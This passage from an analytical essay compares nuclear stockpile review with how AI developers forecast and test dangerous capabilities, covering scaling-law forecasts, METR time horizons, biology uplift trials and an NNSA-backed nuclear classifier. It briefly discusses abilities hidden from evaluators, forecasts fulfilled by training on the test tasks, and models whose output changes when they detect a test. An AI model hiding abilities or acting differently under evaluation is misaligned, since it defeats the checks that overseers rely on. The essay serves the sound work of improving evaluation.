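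The National Academies saw two threats to review by rival laboratories. Staff were moving between the laboratories more often, and officials were encouraging the labs to share codes and methods. Both practices save money and spread knowledge, but they also increase the chance that the two teams will make the same mistake.

The other threat was the loss of people who had seen their own predictions fail. The share of scientists at the design laboratories who had designed or tested a weapon was falling and would reach zero "in the next decade or so", which means about now. There had been no full design competition since 1992. The National Academies proposed holding one about every five years, in which teams would build a prototype that would never enter the stockpile and test it without a nuclear explosion. Designers would learn whether a factory could make what they had drawn, and the tests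 would show that some of their predictions were wrong, but they would not learn whether they could predict a yield.

### The University of California's committee

A panel from 1987 shows that a reviewer can have excellent access and still lack independence. The University of California ran both Los Alamos and Livermore for the government. According to Kiernan's *Weapons Researchers*, about 240 of its faculty had written to the university's president about the laboratories. One accusation was that the designers were deliberately making weapons that needed constant testing, to block a test ban. The president asked this panel, his Scientific and Academic Advisory Committee, to investigate.

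The committee's members spent many days at the two laboratories, read classified documents, received classified briefings and questioned experienced designers. Miller and colleagues wrote that the study went far deeper than any other independent review. The committee rejected the accusation and found the weapons "remarkably robust". It also agreed with the laboratories that confidence in the stockpile could not have stayed as high without nuclear tests. It was most worried about how the laboratories would keep skilled staff under a ban.

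The committee's members had the expertise and the clearances, but they got most of their information from the laboratories they were judging. The committee also belonged to the University of California, which managed those laboratories and had to answer complaints about them. The university Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989) quotes one of the university's senior vice presidents, who said that the committee "takes a narrower view than it should" and that the laboratories inherently would not give a balanced view.

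Money was probably not the main problem, since the university kept only about $4.4 million of the $12.25 million the government paid it in 1989 for running the laboratories, after administrative costs and the state's share. Its reputation and its long relationship with the laboratories were also at stake. Faculty members later voted 64 to 36 percent to phase out the contracts, but the same advisory committee then recommended renewing them, and the university's governing board did so, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy* (1996). By the mid-1990s, the university's chief overseers of the laboratories were being hired from the laboratories and returning to them afterwards.

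Critics inside the laboratories also had reasons to keep quiet. In 1988 the energy secretary told a Livermore audience that he did not favour scientists taking opposite sides in public if it would damage the laboratory. The 1996 report also cites the demotion of Woodruff, a Livermore scientist who had criticised Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory, in the debate over missile defence.

The committee may still have been right. Its finding that past problems had required tests rests on dates, yields and repairs, which are hard to misrepresent to someone who has the documents. Its finding about the designers' motives deserves less weight, because briefings from the accused are poor evidence of their intentions. Kidder also had classified access that year and was far more confident that the laboratories could manage without tests, so access alone did not lead reviewers to the same conclusion.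 The committee would have been more convincing if it had drawn its own list of disappointing tests from the archive and interviewed dissenters in private.

### Why a rival state learns so little

The National Academies hoped their proposals would give everyone, including adversaries, confidence in the American workforce. But a rival state cannot see the test data, the codes or the reviewers' reasoning, which are secret because they would reveal how the warheads work and where they are weak. It also has no reason to care whether a reviewer from Los Alamos is independent of Livermore, since both laboratories work for the same government. That government wants its rivals to believe the weapons work, and it would publish much the same reassuring summary even if it had private doubts.

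Admissions of weakness are more informative. In October 2015 the head of the American weapons programme said that his laboratories could simulate every aspect of a nuclear weapon, according to Physics Today's *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success* (2015). Less than three months later, Peercy told Congress that nobody completely understood the physics. A foreign analyst should give more weight to Peercy's statement, though he was arguing for a new programme of design competitions.

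Outsiders can also see budgets. Spending billions of dollars a year on substitutes for testing shows that a country is serious and can probably attract good scientists, but a country that had found a grave fault would also spend heavily. In 1987 Miller and colleagues wrote that the United States had similarly gained little insight into Soviet weapons since testing went underground in 1963. They could tell from published papers that Soviet scientists understood the physics of many advanced concepts, but they could only guess at what the warheads were like.

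A government's actions may be the best guide to whether it trusts its own weapons, especially actions it would avoid if it doubted them. In 2015 officials said that refurbishing the B61 bomb would let them retire the largest remaining bomb and halve the total number of bombs. A government that actually makes such a cut is relying more heavily on a rebuilt weapon that it has not tested in full. A rival could reasonably infer that the government's leaders believe their experts, but not that the experts are right.

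## Forecasts of AI test results made before training

An AI company can check a forecast of its next model's abilities by training the model, but the forecast is most useful before then, while the company is deciding whether to pay for the training and what safeguards to prepare. Companies can forecast fairly accurately how well a model will predict text. They are much less reliable at forecasting its scores on particular tasks, which safety decisions usually depend on.

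### Extrapolating from small models

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens.

Developers have found that loss tends to fall smoothly as they use more compute, the total number of calculations in training. They describe the fall with a curve:

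loss = a·C^(−b) + c

Here C is the training compute and c is the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The value of a is how far above c the small models start, and b is how quickly that gap closes. The developer trains several small models by the same method, finds the values of a, b and c that best fit their losses, and uses them to calculate the loss for the planned model.

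Suppose a company trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and measures losses of 2.95, 2.70 and 2.50. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.25 and the second by 0.20, which is four-fifths as much. On this kind of curve, each further tenfold increase also brings four-fifths of the previous improvement, so 10^(−b) is 0.8 and b is 0.097. All the improvements together, continued forever, add up to 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 1.25. The floor is therefore 1.70, and a is 1.25 if C counts multiples of the smallest model's compute. The company plans a model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest of the three, or a million times that of the smallest:

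loss = 1.25 × 1,000,000^(−0.097) + 1.70 = 2.03

A loss of 2.03 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13 percent, compared with 8 percent for the largest of the small models.

Three results cannot test a curve with three adjustable numbers, and small errors grow when the company extends the curve this far. If the third loss had been 2.51 instead of 2.50, the forecast would have been 2.11. The company can check the curve by training a fourth model with ten times the compute of the third, which is a thousandth of what the big model would use. The original curve predicts a loss of 2.34 for the fourth model, while the curve fitted to 2.51 predicts 2.37. An outside checker could require the company to fit its curve before training the fourth model, much as a checker might withhold the results of an old nuclear test.

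### From loss to a task score

Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model gets credit only if it does every step correctly. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^50.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

If a task has 50 steps and every step must be right, a small model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would probably fail all of 100 such tasks. Its score would then be the same as that of a model with no ability. As larger models improve from 95 to 99 percent on each step, the score rises from 8 to 61 percent, and someone who had watched only the scores would see an ability appear with almost no warning.

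Predicting that jump would require an extremely accurate forecast of loss. If each step is a single token, the loss per step is 0.020 at a success rate of 98 percent and 0.010 at 99 percent. A forecast that is off by 0.01 could therefore predict a score of 36 percent when the true score is 61 percent. Warhead designers had the same problem when a primary was close to the steep part of its curve.

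The company can do better by measuring how often its small models succeed at each step, extrapolating that rate to the larger model, and raising it to the 50th power for a 50-step task. But this assumes the steps are independent, which they rarely are. A model may notice a mistake and correct it, or misunderstand the task at the start and get everything after that wrong. The company also has to know which steps the task requires, which is difficult for something like finding a new way to break into a computer network.

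The overall loss may also be a poor guide to the steps that matter, because it averages over every kind of text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently on tasks.

Even multiple-choice tests, which have only one step per question, are hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities that a model gives to the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent will pick it if the three wrong answers get 25, 25 and 20 percent, but not if they get 40, 20 and 10 percent. Even a perfect forecast of the right answer's probability is therefore not enough to predict the score.

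### How often the forecasts hold

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and reported that the forecast was highly accurate. The extrapolation was impressive, but it was a single success, and OpenAI published the forecast after it knew the result. Outsiders could not repeat the measurement because the code was private. OpenAI said only that it could reliably predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance.

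Task scores have been harder to predict than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores change as loss falls. The scores closely followed the expected straight-line trend in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

The 39 percent measures how often a line fitted the data well, not how often forecasts came true. A line that fits well can still mispredict the next model's results. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites the same study as showing that only a minority of these trends extrapolate reliably, which is a somewhat stronger claim than that only a minority fit well.

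Work from 2026 is a little more encouraging. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes task forecasts as much noisier than loss forecasts, but cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple curve when developers control the training conditions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. Scores averaged over many subjects rise smoothly with scale, while scores on single tasks may rise, level off or fall. A developer could therefore forecast its model's average score very well and still be wrong about the specific task a regulator is concerned about.

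That paper also introduces a forecasting method that uses the loss on individual tokens instead of the average loss. Over 66 tasks, its errors in predicting accuracy were on average 44 percent smaller than those of a standard curve. The comparison does not show that either method is accurate enough for a safety decision. If the standard curve's forecasts were typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the new method's would still be wrong by nearly 6.

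A developer can also make its forecasts come true. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites evidence that training models on the test tasks makes their scores look more predictable. A company that had predicted a certain score could train its model on those tasks until it reached that score, just as a weapons laboratory could adjust a device after sealing its prediction.

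### A warning during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried the narrower task of predicting during training when one ability would appear. The ability, called induction, is a simple kind of copying. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and A appears again, the model predicts B. A model usually develops a simpler component first, which looks back at the previous token, and Howe used that component as an early sign that induction would appear.

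The main experiment used 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points. The models developed induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The warning came a median of 975 steps before that, and models whose warning came earlier nearly always developed induction earlier too. The fall in loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected a change already under way.

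Howe then fixed a rule, recorded it in a public code repository, and trained new models to test it. Two of the three blind tests used the original rule and the last used a revised one:

| What was new | Range in which the ability should appear | Results inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning | 9 of 10 |
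| A different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the warning came | 5 of 5 |

The study used 118 language-model runs. In 33 of them, Howe made induction impossible, for example by removing all repetition from the training text, to see whether the warning would go off anyway. Without such runs, a method that always predicted the ability would look perfect.

Howe revised the rule because the original failed when ordinary training settings changed. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the time between the warning and the ability. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the warning usually came about 84 percent of the way to the ability's appearance, and based the new rule on that proportion. For a warning at step 5,500, the new rule gives a range 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 under the old one. Five successes with such a wide range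 are weaker evidence than ten with the narrow one, and five predictions without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 45 percent. However, the five results fell within about a quarter of the new range, so a much narrower range would also have contained them.

Several other predictions failed, and Howe lists them:

- In one artificial language, the component was useful for a different purpose. It gave a false warning in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Howe had predicted this, and a rule that also required an early sign in the model's behaviour gave no false warnings.
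- Howe expected the component to form even in text without repetition, and it did not.
- In separate experiments on simpler tasks, another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning. A follow-up test showed that it was largely detecting changes Howe had made to the training, not the approaching ability.

Publishing these failures makes the successes more believable, because it reduces the worry that Howe reported only the best results. But nobody else held the predictions. The repository's dates can show that Howe recorded a rule before publishing the results, but they can't rule out that someone had already trained the models in private. A dishonest researcher could easily have done that, because all the runs fitted on a single consumer graphics card. Nothing suggests that Howe did, and another group could repeat the tests cheaply.

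The harder problem is applying the method to a large commercial model. Howe used tiny language models to study one ability that has a known early sign, and acknowledges that most dangerous abilities have none known. A company also trains its largest model only once, and cannot afford to train 30 copies to calibrate the rule and more with the ability blocked. Even if the method worked, the warning would come after most of the training that precedes the ability, so it could help a company decide whether to pause training but not whether to start.

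### Extending a trend over time

Many public forecasts extend a trend from past models instead of using small models. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (196 days) from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 at the old rate and ten at the new one. If the faster rate held for the whole year, a forecast that extended the old trend would have been too low by a factor of nearly three.

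A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how hard it is to score such predictions. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of it being between about 15 and 40. A month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

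By November, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment and colleagues. That is close to the January forecast Cotra had abandoned and far below the one that replaced it. But this doesn't show that the January forecast was right, because METR had changed the test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Cotra's forecasts were about the old kind of software task, and the old set had become too easy to measure the best models properly.

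The old measurements were also very imprecise. The 95 percent range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra's entire January range would fit inside the uncertainty of a single measurement. That measurement was considerably less precise than the seismic estimates that Americans and Soviets argued over in the 1980s. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's staff called it extremely noisy. It was unclear at the time whether the apparent acceleration was real.

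The estimated time horizon also depends on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a horizon of about 38 hours for the same Claude model on another benchmark, three times METR's estimate.

Figures from ordinary work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. At a success rate of about half, that is far short of 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. It notes that an expert in a field may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses for comparison, which alone could explain most of the difference at a success rate of about half. But at a success rate of 80 percent, the essay finds that benchmarks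 imply task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's data do and 41 times longer than Google's. An accurate forecast of METR's trend could therefore still mislead a company that needs reliable help.

### When a model beats its trend

Google DeepMind tracks its own progress with an index built from 92 tests. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, a 30 percent increase in pace that was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon, which DeepMind opened to the public in October, scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more investment and computing power and said it had found no significant acceleration from using AI in its research.

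The explanation is plausible, because a trend over time doesn't account for how much a company spends. But DeepMind gave it after seeing the score, and a company can nearly always find a reason why its latest model did better than expected. If DeepMind had fitted a curve based on compute to earlier models, it could properly check the explanation by entering Argon's compute and seeing whether the curve gives Argon's score. If Argon's actual score were still higher, something besides compute must have contributed.

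Anthropic's progress departed much further from its earlier trend. METR found that the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A forecaster who had extended the old trend for a year would have predicted about half the actual gain. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause and guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in research. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

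The result surprised people who forecast AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called AI-driven acceleration on this scale "very unexpected", although they had written one of the best-known scenarios of rapid progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year.

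### What warhead designers could rely on

Part of the difficulty is that no settled physics underlies the curves. Weapons scientists can measure how neutrons split plutonium in a separate experiment, and the result applies to every bomb. For a language model, a, b and c are just the values that fit the data, and a developer has to estimate them again when the training method changes. Physics doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either, as Castle Bravo showed, but after that test the designers could identify and measure the reaction they had left out. People still disagree about why Anthropic's index rose so fast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the rise.

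Model designs also change faster than warhead designs did. The research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A curve fitted only to earlier models could not have included this acceleration. The National Research Council thought that a state could deploy with confidence only warheads within the range of designs it had tested. A forecast for a model larger than any yet tested goes beyond the tested range in compute, and often in training method as well.

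Finally, AI test scores have no fixed unit like the kiloton, which is the same amount of energy in a small test and a large one. METR's old set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, which left little room to measure a better model. Cotra also doubts that very long time horizons mean the same thing as short ones. A month-long software project often divides into pieces that different people can do separately, while an hour spent finding one bug usually does not. Going from a 100-hour horizon to a 200-hour one might therefore take less new ability than going from one hour to two, even though both are doublings.

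AI developers do have some advantages. They can run hundreds of small experiments, and they get the full result soon enough to correct the next forecast. Still, their record is shorter than the number of predictions suggests. If a company forecasts a model's scores on 100 tests from the same few small models and the same assumptions about training, one mistake could spoil most of the forecasts. The checker should count how many new models the company has forecast, as well as how many test scores.

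### Whether outsiders can check

The closest thing so far to an outside check took place at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, lists the company's forecasts of future models' results among the data METR could see. An outside checker can therefore get access to such forecasts before the models exist.

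The public learned much less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on the company's policies. Readers of the report have to take METR's word, much as they would with a cleared nuclear panel, except that the company under review decided whether to let METR in.

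Outsiders who rely on released models may also see a different trend. Anthropic had earlier estimated its acceleration at 1.7, while METR got 1.9, partly because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. More documentation does not necessarily help. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the 217-page safety and security report for DeepMind's model, criticizes the report for often giving scores without enough information to interpret them.

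A company could make its forecasts checkable without publishing its methods. Before training, it would seal a forecast that named the exact version of each test, the number of attempts and the tools the model would get, and a range for each score. The forecast would also include a formula for adjusting the ranges if the company used more or less compute than planned. After training, a checker with access to the model and the compute records would apply the formula and run the tests. The company could not blame a wrong forecast on extra compute, because the formula would already have accounted for it.

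## Substitute tests for dangerous AI capabilities

Even an accurate forecast of a test score is of little use for safety unless the score is a good guide to the harm a model could do. When evaluators cannot let a model carry out the harmful act, they have to rely on a substitute test.

Scientists who run partial nuclear tests must similarly infer what they aren't allowed to observe from what they are. But the weapons laboratories had an archive of full tests to compare the partial ones with. No such archive exists for AI-assisted attacks, so the argument depends heavily on assumptions about the substitute.

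### The chain of assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out these assumptions and describes the usual procedure. A company lists the ways its model could cause harm, designs substitute tasks for them, and tries to get the model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, the company restricts it or stops training. Otherwise, the company treats the model as safe.

That last step is sound only if the company has thought of every important route to harm, the substitute test tracks the real ability, and the evaluators have brought out the model's best performance. A company that wants to rule out danger in future models also relies on warning signs, which are simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one.

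| Assumption | How a checker can test it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute tracks the real ability | Compare it with a harder harmless task that is closer to the real one | The step from there to the harmful act |
| Warning signs come first | See in what order earlier models gained harmless abilities | Whether a dangerous ability follows the same order |
| Elicitation is good enough | Hide a known ability in a model and see whether evaluators find it | Abilities hidden in ways nobody thought of |
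| Forecasts are accurate | Score sealed forecasts against the next models | Models built by new methods |

All four must be true for the argument to hold. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the argument would have a 66 percent chance of holding.

A safety argument needs failure on the substitute test to imply failure at the dangerous task, but it doesn't need success on the substitute to imply anything. A written biology exam would be a bad substitute if a model could fail it and still guide someone through the real work. Suppose evaluators give 40 models both a cheap test and a more expensive, realistic one. Thirty models fail the cheap test, and none of those 30 passes the realistic one. At 95 percent confidence, as many as 9.5 percent of models that fail the cheap test could still pass the realistic one. That calculation treats the 30 models as independent cases,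 which they are not if they learned from much of the same text.

A warning sign helps only if someone runs a test after it appears and before the dangerous ability does. Suppose the ability takes twice as much training compute to appear as the sign does. A company that tests each time compute rises fourfold has only an even chance of running a test between the two. Nobody knows how wide the gap is for real dangerous abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that the sign and the ability might appear together if they have the same cause. They also note that there may be few generations of models before one is dangerous, so a company may never build much of a forecasting record.

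They think the assumptions could be justified for misuse by people, because evaluators can study what human attackers would try. They see no way at present to justify them for a model that acts on its own, since it might cause harm without using any of the skills tested. They propose that regulators make companies publish and justify their assumptions, and halt development when the justification is inadequate. They say several assumptions currently fail that standard, so the rule would stop much of the industry almost at once. A company could fairly answer that no weapons laboratory can justify every assumption behind an untested warhead either. The list of assumptions is useful to a checker even if regulators don't halt development.

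### The 2025 laboratory trial

By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Evaluators wanted to know whether this produced "uplift", meaning that AI let people do things they could not do with the internet alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five harmless tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence.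 The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each result came from.

Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

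Too few people finished to show whether AI helped. The 95 percent range for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group.

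Other measures favored the AI group. It did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 steps within the later tasks, though Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17 steps. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose that analysis after the results came in, so it is weaker evidence than the registered measure.

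Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 trial with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and a randomised pilot with ten. The pilot's results tended to favour AI, but it had too few participants to be conclusive.

### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people before the results were known. The group included 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

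| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it refuted the typical forecast. If 27 percent of people with AI could complete the tasks, only about one in a million trials of 77 people would have four or fewer successes. Even at the superforecasters' 16 percent, fewer than one in 200 would.

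The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between the groups are uncertain. Their error matters because evaluators usually rely on such experts to judge whether a substitute test resembles the real task.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the trial affected their estimates of the real danger. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent before the forecasters saw the trial's result and 0.2 percent after. The median would rise to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. The forecasters evidently thought the substitute tracked the danger, but only loosely, and nobody can test whether they were right.

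The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed. Whoever runs the repeat can score these blind predictions too.

### Why computer tests gave a different answer

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The trial was only partly randomised, with 47 people assigned at random and the other ten alternating between working with AI and without it.

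The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar for written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described them as almost five times more likely to succeed, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 percent with AI, or 2.7 times as many people.

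One explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work takes manual skill that is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that wrong advice also contributed. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one core task, which began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing that step, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan. Twelve of those 29 completed the task, which is 41 percent of the people with a workable plan and 21 percent of the 56 originally counted.

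If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who plan well may also be better with their hands. However, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about current models.

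Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This need not contradict the Active Site trial, where a few people succeeded even without AI, because uplift depends on how many more people succeed with AI than without it.

The trial also measured the participants' skill at using AI. In the computer study, the models working alone often beat the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and the heaviest users did no better than the rest on the task where the team could check this. Real attackers might learn to use the models better or have more time. But Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, help that an attacker could not count on. These differences bias the trial's result in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their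 size.

Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some written biology tests, but it took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The METR essay, by one of the trial's authors, suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. This is a sensible way to calibrate the quicker tests, provided a company can tighten its safeguards if the trial finds more risk than they did. As the essay acknowledges, that won't work for a release the company cannot reverse.

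Companies often rely on much less evidence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial comparing how much its model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant's score was far from the others. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model offers novices material help. A trial like this cannot support such a firm conclusion. Even if ten novices had used a model and all had failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26 percent.

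### The nuclear agency's secret tests

Nuclear weapons pose a different problem, because the people best able to judge a model's answers may not discuss them in public. In April 2024 the NNSA, which runs the American weapons programme, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests took place in a top secret environment.

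The agency's staff know how a weapon works, so they can tell whether an answer is right without anyone building anything. That makes their judgement better than most substitute tests. But publishing the questions and scores could show readers which information matters most. The agency tested Claude for a year, but the results are not public.

The published numbers are for a later product, a classifier that Anthropic built using the agency's list of warning signs. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic tested it on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

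If all the errors were worrying prompts that the classifier missed, about 73 percent of the 300 prompts must have been worrying, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms on 80 prompts is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7 percent. Worrying conversations are rare in real use. If one in 10,000 were worrying, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each worrying conversation. Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second check then cleared.

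Anthropic also describes an accidental blind test, in which the classifier flagged worrying prompts from staff who did not know it was running. The company does not say how many prompts there were. All these results measure how well a filter recognises a subject, not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon, which is what the agency's secret tests were for.

### One model, several scores

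A test score measures a model in a particular setup, which includes the instructions, tools and number of attempts. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside software for running models as agents raised the models' average success on a programming test by almost 40 percent.

When a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the relevant score is the highest one from any test setup, because an attacker can adapt the setup too. A developer that tests only with its own basic software could miss a gain that better software would produce, and that gain might appear months after release. Scores from one standard setup may still be reasonable for comparing products.

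Scores also depend on whether a test requires one correct answer or several in a row. If a model is right 97 percent of the time on a single try and its errors are independent, it would get five tries in a row right only 86 percent of the time.

Which score matters depends on the attack. The model has to be consistent if the process has many steps and the attacker cannot spot a mistake, but one success is enough if the attacker can easily tell when an attempt has worked, as with breaking into a computer. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. An evaluator who reported only consistent performance would badly understate that danger.

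Two models with equal scores on a substitute test may also differ on the task it stands in for. Evaluators can find the difference by having both models do the task, unless the task is dangerous. In that case, an evaluator who inferred that one model was safe because another with the same score had caused no harm could be wrong and have no way to find out.

### When the model responds to the test

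A language model receives the test as part of its input, so any wording that marks the task as a test, or gives it a particular purpose, can change the output. Warhead tests differ in this respect, because attaching instruments to a warhead's primary does not reduce its yield.

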